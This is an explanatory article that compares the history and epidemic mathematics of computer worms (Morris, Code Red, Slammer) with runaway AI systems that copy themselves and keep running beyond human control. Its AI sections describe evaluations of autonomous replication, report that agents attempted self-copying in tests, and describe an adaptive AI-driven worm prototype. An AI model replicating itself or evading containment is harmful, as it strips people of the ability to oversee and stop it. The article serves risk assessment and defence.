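# Self-propagating malware as a precedent for runaway AI

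## What self-propagating malware is, and why it is compared with runaway AI

A computer worm is malicious software, or malware, that copies itself from one computer to another without the attacker having to break into each one. The idea is older than the internet. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American research company BBN, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between mainframes on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that copied itself instead of moving. Creeper printed a message and did no damage. It could have reached at most 28 machines, whose operators were collaborators in the project. Tomlinson also wrote a second program, Reaper, to delete it.

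Later worms ran on machines without the owners' consent. According to Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. People who study artificial intelligence are now interested in this history because it is the main real experience we have with software that spreads by itself, sometimes further than its author wanted.

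The *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a virus as code that inserts copies of itself into other programs or data files, often when a user opens or runs something. A worm is self-contained and usually runs without anyone's help. InformIT's *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a textbook chapter, reports that even members of the Computer Antivirus Researchers Organization disagree about what counts as a worm. The dispute matters little for a comparison with AI, which depends on whether a person has to direct each new infection.

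### One infection, from entry to the next copy

Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in 2001, is a convenient example because it did little besides spread. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes the stages a worm goes through.

Self-propagating malware first has to find a target. Code Red probed internet addresses for machines running IIS, Microsoft's web-server software. The Morris worm of 1988 instead read lists of other computers on the machine it had already entered, because so few internet addresses were in use at the time that most probes would have found no computer.

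When Code Red reached a server with the right flaw, it got in using an exploit, which is code that turns a software flaw into access to a computer or control of it. Some exploits only raise the privileges of an intruder who is already inside. For the most damaging kind of worm, Halstead and Righetti say the exploit must run the attacker's code remotely, need no click from a user, give the attacker at least an administrator's rights, and work against software on more than ten million systems.

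Code Red started running on a new host immediately, because a web server is always on and listening for connections. Melissa, an email worm, ran only when somebody opened an attachment. Worms also differ in how they transfer their code. Many send all of it during the attack, but Blaster sent the exploit first, and the victim machine then connected back to download the rest.

Once running, a worm may carry out its payload, the part that does the intended work rather than spreading the worm. Code Red's payload was a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and a ransomware worm's payload encrypts files. Weaver and colleagues found that by far the most common worms had no payload or one that did not work. Such worms can still do harm. The Morris worm and the 2003 worm Slammer caused disruption just through the load they put on machines and networks.

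Each new copy of a worm also starts looking for targets, so the number of machines searching grows with every infection. This makes the worm's early growth exponential. Code Red infected about 360,000 machines in roughly 12 hours. That was a small fraction of the ten million or so machines that ran IIS, but Weaver and colleagues cite evidence that it was nearly every vulnerable server open to the public internet.

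A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, so the worm can no longer use it to infect the machine. The software's maker must first learn of the flaw (one it doesn't yet know about is called a "zero-day") and then write the patch. The machines' owners must then install it, and their delay can do more damage than the maker's. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a patch for the flaw behind both WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most destructive worms of 2017, had been available for months before either struck.

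Code Red needed nothing further from its author after release, but many later programs keep receiving instructions. A botnet is a network of infected computers that take orders from an operator, typically to send spam or flood websites with traffic. The orders, and updates to the malware, reach the computers through a command channel. This channel lets the operator revise a program that has already spread, but defenders can attack it. If every copy fetches its updates from one site, removing that site cuts them all off. Weaver and colleagues noted as early as 2003 that defenders lose this option when copies pass code among themselves.

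### Containment and eradication

NIST distinguishes containment from eradication, but news reports tend to describe either one as "stopping" a worm. Containment means stopping the spread and preventing further damage, for instance by cutting off the operator, though infected machines may remain. Eradication means removing the malware from infected machines, and full eradication means removing it from all of them.

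If a worm infects 40 of an office's 300 computers through a file-sharing service, the administrators can contain it by switching the service off. The worm stops spreading but keeps running on those 40 computers. Patching them fixes the vulnerability but does not delete the worm. If the administrators clean only 39 and switch the service back on while other machines are still unpatched, the one they missed can restart the outbreak. NIST advises keeping the restrictions in place until so few infected and vulnerable machines remain that a new outbreak would matter little, which is a lower standard than eradication.

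An office has administrators with the right to clean every machine in it, but the internet does not. A program called CRClean was written to counter Code Red II, a separate worm that left a back door on the computers it infected. CRClean would have waited for an infected machine to probe it, then broken into that machine, removed Code Red II and installed itself in the worm's place. Nobody released it, but its design shows the difficulty, because cleaning a stranger's computer from outside meant breaking into it a second time.

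### What a runaway AI system would be

A runaway AI system copies itself, obtains the computing power to run the copies, and keeps operating without human direction or against it. RAND, an American research institute, designed a crisis exercise around such systems. Partway through, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents (AI models with tools that let them take actions on computers) had carried out the cyberattack they faced and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive. The exercise illustrates the concern but is not evidence for it.

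A more exact account of the underlying ability comes from Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and they used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

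- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Autonomous replication, in the narrower sense, means that an AI system copies itself to new machines and runs there without human help. Worms have always done the equivalent, but a program like Code Red can't earn money or change its strategy after a failure.

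Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off the list. They did not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or get away from its developer, because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after someone had leaked or stolen the model. The same reasoning covers open-weight models, which have nothing to escape from because anyone can download and run their trained parameters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind use similar ideas, called "model autonomy" and "self-proliferation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the three schemes and identifies their key elements as acquiring resources, self-replication and self-improvement.

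A system that can replicate itself would not necessarily do so unprompted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) therefore distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from AI agents that replicate on their own initiative. The paper cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute reported no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations over that period. AI agents have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but typically when something in the situation prompted them.

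The distinction matters for assigning blame and designing safeguards, but less for the question of control. Worms have no initiative, yet several have spread beyond their creators' control. A criminal who deliberately releases an AI worm could lose control of it in the same way.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison rests mainly on how little control the author has after release, and hardly at all on how clever the software is. Whoever releases a worm does not order each infection, so nobody can stop the spread by interrupting the orders. The copies run on other people's machines and at other people's expense. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's cost for each additional infection at close to zero, so the spread can continue after the author's money or interest runs out. An author who has a change of heart has little more power over the copies than anyone else,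 unless they built in a way to recall them. The same would be true of an AI system that had copied itself onto strangers' hardware.

Unlike a runaway AI, a classic worm cannot devise new ways to break into a computer. Guan and colleagues write that each worm ships with a "fixed repertoire" of flaws to attack. Some worms carry several exploits, but the worm's author chose them all before release, and patching those flaws has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. An AI-driven worm could instead examine each machine it meets, work out an attack for that machine, and try something else if the attack failed. Patching one flaw would protect a computer against only one method. Guan and colleagues have built a laboratory prototype that works roughly this way.

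This is a serious objection to drawing simple lessons from past worms, because the remedy that worked on them depended on a limitation that AI may remove. Two things complicate the objection.

People have adapted malware all along. An attacker made the Slapper worm by taking the source code of an earlier worm, Scalper, and adding a new exploit. Weaver and colleagues concluded that an attacker with such a ready-made framework could release a worm almost as soon as a flaw became public. Botnet operators can also send new code to machines they already control. Defenders have therefore faced adapting opponents before, but those opponents were people, who could get tired or be arrested.

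The other complication, size, favours the defenders. Slammer fitted into a single network packet and could run on any machine with the right flaw. A language model is vastly larger and needs specialised processors to run at a useful speed. In the prototype that Guan and colleagues built, only machines with such processors run the model, and copies on weaker devices send their questions to those machines. Infecting another device therefore does not always create another independent copy.

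### Four questions for every case

Worms, botnets and AI systems differ enough that a bare list of outbreaks would prove very little. Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. **Did it exceed its author's intent?** A program can spread further than planned, or faster, or do more damage, and these do not always go together. Slammer owed its great speed to its single-packet design, an effect that Weaver and colleagues call inadvertent.
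2. **What stopped its spread?** It may have been a patch, a block on network traffic, or a kill switch (a condition, planned or accidental, that makes malware stop running or spreading). Or the worm may simply have run out of targets, as Code Red largely did, in which case the defenders can take little credit.
3. **Was it ever removed?** This is the question of eradication, and the answer can be no for many years after the outbreak has left the news.
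4. **Who did the adapting?** If nobody did, a long survival mostly reflects how badly people look after their computers. If human operators did, it reflects their persistence as well. Only adaptation by the software itself would bear directly on runaway AI.

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Mathematical models show how fast a worm can spread and how quickly defenders would have to act, if their assumptions hold, but they don't address intent. Case histories are the best source on intent because they can draw on court records and the code, but historians write about the notorious worms and neglect the many that spread little. Takedowns, in which defenders seize or disrupt a botnet's command channel, come closest to a natural experiment because the channel stops working on a known date and researchers can then see whether the operators rebuild. Studying removal requires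 counts of infected machines over several years, which can be inaccurate because one internet address may stand for many computers or one computer may use many addresses.

Laboratory tests can show that software is able to adapt by itself, at least on a network the testers built. Incident reports concern real systems, but they often come from the company whose product or network was involved, and they cover only what somebody noticed. Forecasts are informed opinion. Halstead and Righetti drew their forecasts from rounds of 17 to 21 respondents between July 2025 and January 2026. The respondents' median dates for AI that could help moderately skilled hackers write the most powerful exploits were 2029 and 2031, but Halstead and Righetti now think those dates look too late.

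## What the mathematics of worm spread says about containment

The standard equation for worm spread comes from epidemiology, where it describes a disease from which nobody recovers. It relates a worm's speed to the time defenders have to react.

Let i be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Let β be the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can find and break into per hour at the start, when almost none of the others has the worm yet. Later on, many of the machines it finds already carry the worm, and only a fraction 1 − i of its hits produce a new infection. Each infected machine therefore adds β(1 − i) new ones per hour, and together they raise the infected share at the rate

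di/dt = βi(1 − i)

While the infected share i is small, it grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/β hours (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Growth slows as targets run out, which gives the curve an S shape.

For a worm that picks internet addresses at random, β depends on how many machines are vulnerable and how fast each infected machine sends probes. The internet's older addressing scheme has 2^32 addresses, about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to vulnerable machines, a random probe finds one with probability N/2^32, so an infected machine that sends r probes per second has β = rN/2^32 per second. At the same probe rate, a worm with twice as many potential victims spreads twice as fast.

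Now suppose that owners clean or disconnect infected machines at a rate γ, so that each machine spreads the worm for 1/γ hours on average. The equation becomes

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

At the start i is close to zero, so the right-hand side is close to (β − γ)i, and the outbreak grows only if β exceeds γ. An infected machine infects about β/γ others before somebody deals with it, so the worm dies out if that number is below one.

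This version assumes that a cleaned machine can be infected again. That was true of Code Red, which lived only in memory, so restarting a server removed the worm but left the flaw. If β exceeds γ, the worm never dies out, and the infected share of vulnerable machines settles at 1 − γ/β, which is half if γ is half of β. If cleaning also fixes the flaw, the worm runs out of targets. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) describes the classical model for that case, in which the number of infected machines rises only while the share still vulnerable is above γ/β. Patching before an outbreak helps because it lowers that share.

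### Code Red and Slammer against the equation

Code Red tested the model partly by accident. Its first version, in July 2001, started the random-number generator at the same value on every machine, so all copies probed the same list of addresses. They mostly found machines that other copies had already tried, and the worm spread slowly. An otherwise almost identical version without that mistake appeared on 19 July and caused the main outbreak. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, counted just over 359,000 infected machines by watching a large block of mostly unused addresses, where nearly any incoming probe is suspicious. New infections peaked at over 2,000 a minute.

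The simple equation fits the rise in infections well. The *Code-Red* measurements give a β of 1.6 per hour, and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, got 1.8 from probes arriving at a single organisation. But with the observed 11 probes per second, the formula rN/2^32 predicts a β of about 3.3 per hour, roughly twice the fitted values.

The model also gives a poor estimate of how many machines remain vulnerable. Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, as programmed. Staniford and colleagues fitted a β of only 0.7 to this second outbreak and inferred that fewer than 40% of the original targets were left. But Moore and colleagues, who probed a daily sample of the infected machines, found that only 32% of them had been patched before the second outbreak. That outbreak reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, three-quarters of the July figure.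 Either something besides patching slowed the worm, or one of the measurements is wrong.

Researchers also disagree about how the July outbreak of Code Red ended. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had found nearly all its targets several hours before its programmed stop at midnight, Greenwich time. Zou and colleagues note that the number of probes then fell for several hours. The simple equation can't explain that fall, because it assumes infected machines never stop probing. They added two effects, people patching and filtering during the day and the worm's own traffic clogging routers, and estimated that Code Red had reached only about 60% of the vulnerable servers online by early evening. This doesn't settle the matter, since a model with more adjustable parts will usually fit better. But the observed fall in probes suggests that defenders did more to slow Code Red than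 the "ran out of targets" account implies.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, explains that Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried, whereas Slammer attacked with a single packet and was limited only by each infected machine's internet connection.

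The formula for β works well for Slammer. The researchers counted about 75,000 infected machines, each sending about 4,000 probes per second on average, which gives a doubling time of ten seconds. The researchers regard 75,000 as an undercount, and a larger number would bring the prediction closer to the observed 8.5 seconds. The S-shaped curve matched the measured probes extremely well for the first few minutes, then failed abruptly because Slammer had filled the networks it was travelling through and the equation has no term for limited bandwidth.

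### How much time defenders have

If one of 300,000 vulnerable machines is infected, pure doubling would bring the total to 150,000 after about 17 steps. The equation gives 18, because doubling slows towards the middle of the curve.

| Doubling time | From one machine to 150,000 | Average time within which defenders must clean or cut off each infected machine (1/β) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | under 3 minutes | 12 seconds |
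| 37 minutes (Code Red, as published) | about 11 hours | 53 minutes |
| 2 days | about 36 days | just under 3 days |

The 37-minute doubling time comes from *Inside the Slammer Worm* and looks too long. A β of 1.6 to 1.8 per hour implies that infections double every 23 to 26 minutes and reach half of the 300,000 machines in seven or eight hours. An outbreak with a β of 1.6 grows 2.7-fold in 37.5 minutes (one hour divided by 1.6), so somebody may have mislabelled that figure as the doubling time. The difference is a few hours, which doesn't change what people could do in the time.

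People cannot react fast enough to contain a worm like Slammer once it is loose. Many sites started filtering its traffic within an hour, which is quick for a human response, and this relieved their networks. But by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Only automatic defences already in place could have limited the spread.

A worm spreading at Code Red's pace leaves people time to notice it, telephone colleagues, set up filters by hand and unplug servers, but not to patch most machines, even when a patch already exists. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Code Red exploited more than three weeks before the main outbreak. In the last week of July, after worldwide news coverage, the share of infected machines that had been patched rose by about 1.5 percentage points a day. Treated as a removal rate, that is over 2,000 times too slow to stop the worm.

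A doubling time of two days is close to that of the AI-driven prototype of Guan and colleagues, which spread to about 20 machines in a week on a small laboratory network. Five weeks is long enough for a software company to write and test a patch and for internet providers and governments to agree on what to block. Patching at the July 2001 pace would still be about 20 times too slow, so people would have to patch much faster. People can speed up, as they did when Code Red came back in August and the patched share doubled to 64%.

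Those five weeks also start at release, not at discovery. After 20 days the worm would be on only about 1,000 machines, and if it did nothing conspicuous, perhaps nobody would know about it. Staniford and colleagues worried in 2002 about slow worms that hide in normal traffic for this reason. They also noted that the first 10,000 infections take up most of the time a worm needs to spread. An attacker who starts with 10,000 machines instead of one skips 13 of the 18 doublings, which cuts the five weeks to about ten days.

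### How fast and how widely to block

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) studied what it would take to stop a worm by blocking its traffic. They had ruled out patching as an emergency measure because most machines had taken sixteen days to eliminate the flaw that Code Red used. Blocking looked more promising because a machine can in principle do it without human help. Recognising a worm's traffic is also easier than understanding the flaw it uses.

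The researchers simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the 2^32 addresses and each infected machine sending ten probes per second. In the first set of runs, every machine on the internet took part in the defence. The researchers varied the reaction time, measured from a machine's infection to the moment when all machines acted on it. They considered the defence fully effective if it held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Because chance affects how quickly a worm starts to spread, they ran each case at least 100 times and judged it by the 95th percentile, close to the worst outcome, instead of the average.

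They compared two methods:

- **Address blacklisting** refuses all traffic from machines known to be infected. It worked if the reaction time was under 20 minutes.
- **Content filtering** refuses any traffic that contains a known signature of the worm, whichever machine sent it. It worked with a reaction time of up to two hours.

The 20 minutes follow from the threshold derived above. Blacklisting a machine is a form of removal, so the average infected machine must be blacklisted before it has infected one other, which means within 1/β. With ten probes per second and 360,000 targets, 1/β is 19.9 minutes. If blacklisting takes longer, it only slows the worm, which eventually infects every target. Blacklisting must also be repeated in time for each new infection, whereas filtering can use a signature from the first captured copy to block all the others.

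Faster worms leave less time to respond, whether by blacklisting or filtering. At 100 probes per second, holding the worm to 10% of machines requires a reaction within 3 minutes by blacklisting or 18 minutes by filtering. At 1,000 probes per second, even filtering has to start within about 2 minutes. Slammer, released around the time the paper came out, averaged 4,000 probes per second, though it had fewer potential victims.

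Moore and colleagues then dropped the assumption that everybody takes part, and placed the filters on a map of the internet as it was in July 2001. Containment depended heavily on who took part. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edge of three-quarters of customer networks still let the Code Red-like worm infect over a quarter of vulnerable machines in a day. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers held it below 5%, because so much of everyone else's traffic passes through them. But even when the top 100 providers took part and blocked about 99% of the paths between machines, a worm sending 100 probes per second infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted.

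The paper reached the pessimistic conclusion that defenders would need automatic detection within minutes and cooperation covering nearly all internet paths. This applies to fast worms that search at random. For a worm whose infections double every two days, a delay of minutes hardly matters, and the difficult part is getting enough network operators to act together.

*Internet Quarantine* notes in a footnote that content filtering relies on all copies of a worm looking alike. This limitation matters more for software that can adapt. If a worm changes its form often enough, defenders may need a separate signature for each infected machine, and filtering then works no better than blacklisting. For the simulated Code Red, that would cut the time available to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

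### Why no program can detect every virus

No program can recognise all malware, both known and new, whether it uses signatures or another method. Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first academic experiments with computer viruses, proved this in a few lines in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984).

No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus, meaning whether it infects other programs. If such a detector, D, existed, someone could write a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of the result. If D classifies this program as a virus, the program infects nothing, and if D classifies it as not a virus, it infects other programs, so D is wrong either way. A well-known proof uses the same method to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

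Cohen made a similar argument about viruses that disguise themselves. A virus can insert meaningless statements into each copy of itself, and no program can always tell whether two such versions are really the same. Cohen (1987) concluded more broadly in *Computer Viruses* that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

Cohen's proof only rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, and antivirus software catches malware every day without meeting that standard. Cohen wrote that some scheme can detect any particular virus. If a virus always begins with the line 1234567, it's enough to refuse to run programs that begin that way. If the attacker then changes the line, the defender can update the check. Cohen expected this back-and-forth to continue, with neither side winning for good.

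A defender who accepts some mistakes can instead ignore the program's text and watch for behaviour that is rare in normal use. Moore and colleagues counted a machine as having Code Red if it sent at least two probes to web addresses where no computer existed. A few uninfected machines might do that, and a worm could be written to avoid it, but the researchers found hundreds of thousands of infected machines this way without inspecting them. An adaptive worm could change its code and methods of attack, but it would still have to contact other machines to spread.

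Cohen also anticipated the removal threshold. He wrote that unless people shut down some services, removal is likely to fail if the removal program spreads more slowly than the virus. In the notation used here, γ has to be larger than β.

### When a worm has more than one way in

The models above treat a machine as either vulnerable or safe, which suits a worm that exploits one flaw. A simple calculation, not taken from a published model, can illustrate the case of several flaws. Suppose a worm can exploit k flaws, and each machine's owner has fixed each flaw with probability p, independently of the others. A machine is safe only if its owner has fixed all k flaws, so the share of safe machines is p^k.

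If owners fix each flaw on 90% of machines (p = 0.9), a worm that exploits one flaw leaves 90% of machines safe. Five flaws leave 59% safe, and ten leave 35%. To keep 90% safe against ten flaws, owners would have to fix each one on about 99% of machines. Additional flaws also make the worm spread faster, because β is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines. When the vulnerable share rises from 10% to 65%, a worm that searches at the same rate spreads six and a half times as fast, and the time available for blacklisting falls from 20 minutes to about three.

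The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each flaw is fixed independently of the others. Somebody who hasn't installed one update has probably skipped others too. In the extreme case, the same 10% of owners neglect every update and the rest install them all, so 90% of machines are safe no matter how many flaws the worm can exploit. The truth is presumably somewhere between this extreme and independence. Suppose that four-fifths of machines have careful owners who fix each flaw with probability 0.99, and the other fifth have owners who do so with probability 0.54. The average is still 0.9, but the share of machines safe from a worm that exploits ten flaws is now 72%, about double the share under independence.

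Code Red offers some evidence for clustering. By mid-August 2001, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Machines at American university addresses were patched more often than those at commercial ones. The number of active infections rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which suggests that many of the victims were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Such users are unlikely to patch it against any flaw. But these figures cover a single flaw, so they show only that neglect is uneven, and it remains an assumption that the same people would neglect the next one.

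Evidence about individual machines is harder to find. Over several months, the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory recorded attacks from 139,000 machines with Code Red, 125,000 with Code Red II and 63,000 with Nimda, another worm of that year. Staniford and colleagues report that 20,000 of these machines had two of the worms and 1,000 had all three. If the worms had independently infected the six million or so servers running Microsoft's web software at the time, the expected numbers would have been fewer than 6,000 with two worms and about 30 with all three.

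That looks like strong clustering, but the comparison is rough. Code Red II used the same flaw as Code Red, and Nimda could get in through the back door that Code Red II left behind, so a computer could catch more than one of these worms without its owner being neglectful. On the other hand, many computers change their internet address from day to day, which would hide machines that caught more than one worm.

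Clustering therefore makes the p^k figure too pessimistic, probably by a good deal, but it doesn't remove the problem. In the example with careful and careless owners, a worm that exploits ten flaws can infect 28% of machines, against 10% for a worm that exploits one, and it spreads nearly three times as fast. It can infect almost all the machines in the careless fifth. Their owners are also the least likely to clean them, which is one reason infections can decline so slowly after an outbreak.

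## The Morris worm of 1988: an experiment that spread faster than its author intended

The first programs called worms were written to do useful work. In the late 1970s John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wrote programs that found idle computers on the centre's network and split a large computation among them. They took the name from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, as Spafford notes in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991).

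Shoch and Hupp reported in *The Worm Programs* (1982) that they once left a small worm running overnight and came back to find that dozens of computers had crashed. When they restarted one, the worm took it over, loaded its program and crashed it again. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines. Each crash left the worm a machine short, so it looked for another. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a network message that told every running copy to quit. Sending it stopped the worm, but by then about 100 machines around the building had crashed.

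Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm, which had no emergency stop, on 2 November 1988. The internet then connected about 60,000 computers, and its main users were American researchers. Overnight the worm reached machines across the country and brought many of them to a standstill. Eugene Spafford of Purdue University ran the mailing list where people compared notes about it. Eichin and Rochlis helped take the program apart at MIT, and *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) describes the outbreak from there. Researchers later reused Morris's name for a laboratory worm that spreads through AI prompts.

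### Several ways in

The worm could run only on Digital's VAX and Sun Microsystems' Sun-3 computers, and only under versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's version. It had several ways to reach them. The standard mail program, sendmail, had a testing feature that let a remote computer send it commands to run, and many manufacturers and administrators left it switched on. A service called finger, which gave out public information about a computer's users, didn't check the length of the requests it received, so an overlong request could overwrite part of its memory and make it run the worm's code. The finger attack worked only on VAX machines.

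The worm also guessed passwords. It tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the computer's spelling dictionary. Some sites told Spafford that the worm quickly found more than half of their passwords. People often used the same password on several machines, so one guess could open more than one. Many computers also let users of certain other computers log in without a password, which helped the worm spread through an office or department once it had infected one machine there.

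Fixing one flaw therefore didn't make a computer safe. Staff at Purdue learned this on the afternoon after the release, when machines with a repaired mail program were infected again. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the mail patch was not enough, but hadn't announced it.

### The one-in-seven rule

Morris tried to stop copies of the worm from accumulating on a single machine. Each new copy checked whether another was already running there, and if so, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. An administrator could have exploited this check by running a harmless program that responded as the worm would. To get round that defence, Morris made one copy in seven skip the check and keep running.

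The one-in-seven rule applied to every new copy, and copies arrived so often that they could accumulate even at that rate. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 attempted infections from Cornell machines between midnight and 7:30 the next morning. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 copies would have stayed under this rule alone. The number on a vulnerable machine would have been lower, because a copy that had infected a machine did not try to infect it again for up to 12 hours. Morris had expected restarts to keep the numbers down, since restarting a machine removed the worm, but he badly underestimated how fast machines would be reinfected.

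Spafford thinks the one-in-seven rule was probably the main reason machines became overloaded. Eichin and Rochlis found other faults in the check that also added to the load. If several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of one another, all of them could stay. A copy that was set to quit still did part of its password guessing first, which took a lot of computing time. And on a busy machine, copies often responded to one another too slowly, so the check failed and the new copy stayed. The more copies a machine had, the more likely it was to keep the next one. Lowering the fraction below one in seven would therefore have helped less than it might seem.

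Machines with several copies also attacked others faster. Eichin and Rochlis suggest that the attack rate may have been proportional to the number of copies, in which case β in the simple growth model would have risen during the outbreak instead of staying constant. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run on one computer, normally below 10, rose to 100 in about an hour. Princeton's main computer reached 68 and crashed.

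Spafford, whose account first appeared in 1989, before the trial, found no code in the worm intended to damage computers. He also found nothing to halt its spread, and several measures to hide it. He concluded that Morris had probably released it deliberately and meant it to spread widely. The overload, however, looks like a mistake, although Spafford did not rule out that Morris wanted to clog the network.

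The overload caused by Morris's mistake did most of the damage, but it also revealed the worm and so probably shortened the outbreak. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, cites experts who thought a slightly improved version could have gone unnoticed for weeks.

### From release to working fixes

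Most of the times below come from Spafford's chronology and are in US Eastern time. He warns that they are approximate, because some computers' clocks were wrong.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, about 5 pm | The worm runs on a machine at Cornell, possibly as a last test |
| 9 pm | Staff at Stanford find it |
| 11:40 pm | Researchers at Berkeley identify two of its ways in |
| Thursday, 3:34 am | An anonymous warning explains how to stop it |
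| 5:54 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley sends out a patch for the mail program |
| 7:19 pm | Bostic sends patches for the mail and finger programs, which arrive corrupted |
| 9:20 pm | Staff at Purdue confirm a simple way to block the worm without changing any system software |
| Friday, 5:20 pm | Bostic posts the final patches |

The anonymous warning came from Andy Sudduth at Harvard, whom Morris had telephoned. Sudduth posted it ten and a half hours after the worm's first known run, and it contained most of what administrators needed to know. It began, "There may be a virus loose on the internet", and listed three precautions, including one for the flaw in finger, which nobody fighting the worm had yet found.

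Almost nobody received Sudduth's message in time, because it got stuck at a mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis print the message's routing record, which shows it reached MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, just over 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. (They describe delays of 20 hours and then 6, which doesn't match the dates in the record.) By then other people had found the same flaws independently. Edward Wang at Berkeley worked out the finger attack at about eight on Thursday morning, but his colleagues didn't read his email about it for more than 12 hours.

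Many sites had meanwhile disconnected from the network. The Defense Communications Agency closed the mail links between the Arpanet and Milnet, the military's unclassified network, from 11:30 am on Thursday until 11 am on Friday. Eichin and Rochlis judged complete disconnection very effective at keeping the worm out of a site. Shutting off only the mail was much worse, because it blocked news of the fixes but left the worm's other routes open. It also delayed mail to other sites using the same relay, in some cases by 20 hours. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected throughout, and their teams could share their work on the worm.

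The people fighting the worm depended on the network it was attacking. Many administrators first heard of the worm from newspapers or television. Even messages that got through were hard to trust, because a patch from a stranger could have introduced a new flaw. When the MIT team telephoned Berkeley early on Friday to exchange code, they struggled to convince the person who answered that they were not the attackers.

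### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Nobody counted the computers that the worm infected, and the figure of about 6,000 that histories usually give comes from a guess about MIT. On the Thursday evening, two MIT managers estimated in a television interview that the worm had infected 10% of the university's 2,000 machines, a figure that Eichin and Rochlis call "a pure guess". The managers also mentioned that the internet had about 60,000 computers, and journalists applied the 10% to all of them. Some reports explained the calculation, while others said that the worm had hit at least 6,000 computers.

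The method assumes that every site resembled MIT, but sites differed greatly. At the research institute SRI, between a third and a half of the roughly 120 machines in one centre had the worm. At the University of Pennsylvania, all the machines it attacked were immune. GAO reports that a Harvard researcher who asked users around the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections. That estimate is also shaky, because someone at Stanford reported that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus, which would mean over 1,250 infections there alone. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few thousand infections in total.

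Estimates of the cost are no better. The same Harvard researcher put it at between $100,000 and $10 million, a range too wide to be much use. Even the lower figure is too low, since NASA's Ames Research Center and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory together reported losses of $172,500, mostly in staff time.

### Why people could remove it

Reynolds (1989) says in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* that the worm was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours. Network monitors kept recording attempted infections, apparently from leftover copies, until early December. They recorded none after that, so the worm seems to have been eradicated, not just contained, although no one could inspect every machine.

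Each copy of the worm ran in memory and deleted its files from the disk after starting up, so restarting a computer removed it. The computer could then be reinfected if neighbouring machines still had the worm. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center tried for some time to clean their computers, but the machines kept reinfecting one another. Administrators also had to block the routes the worm used to get in and clean the machines that theirs trusted.

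Code Red, 13 years later, also vanished on restart, but it came back within two weeks because most owners hadn't installed the patch. Much of the difference in 1988 was due to the people responsible for the machines, who were few enough for personal contacts to matter. At a meeting on 8 November, about 50 experts and officials credited the quick recovery almost entirely to the "old-boy network" of Unix specialists, who knew whom to call and whose patches to trust. Many of these specialists also had the source code of the affected programs and could fix them themselves. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches.

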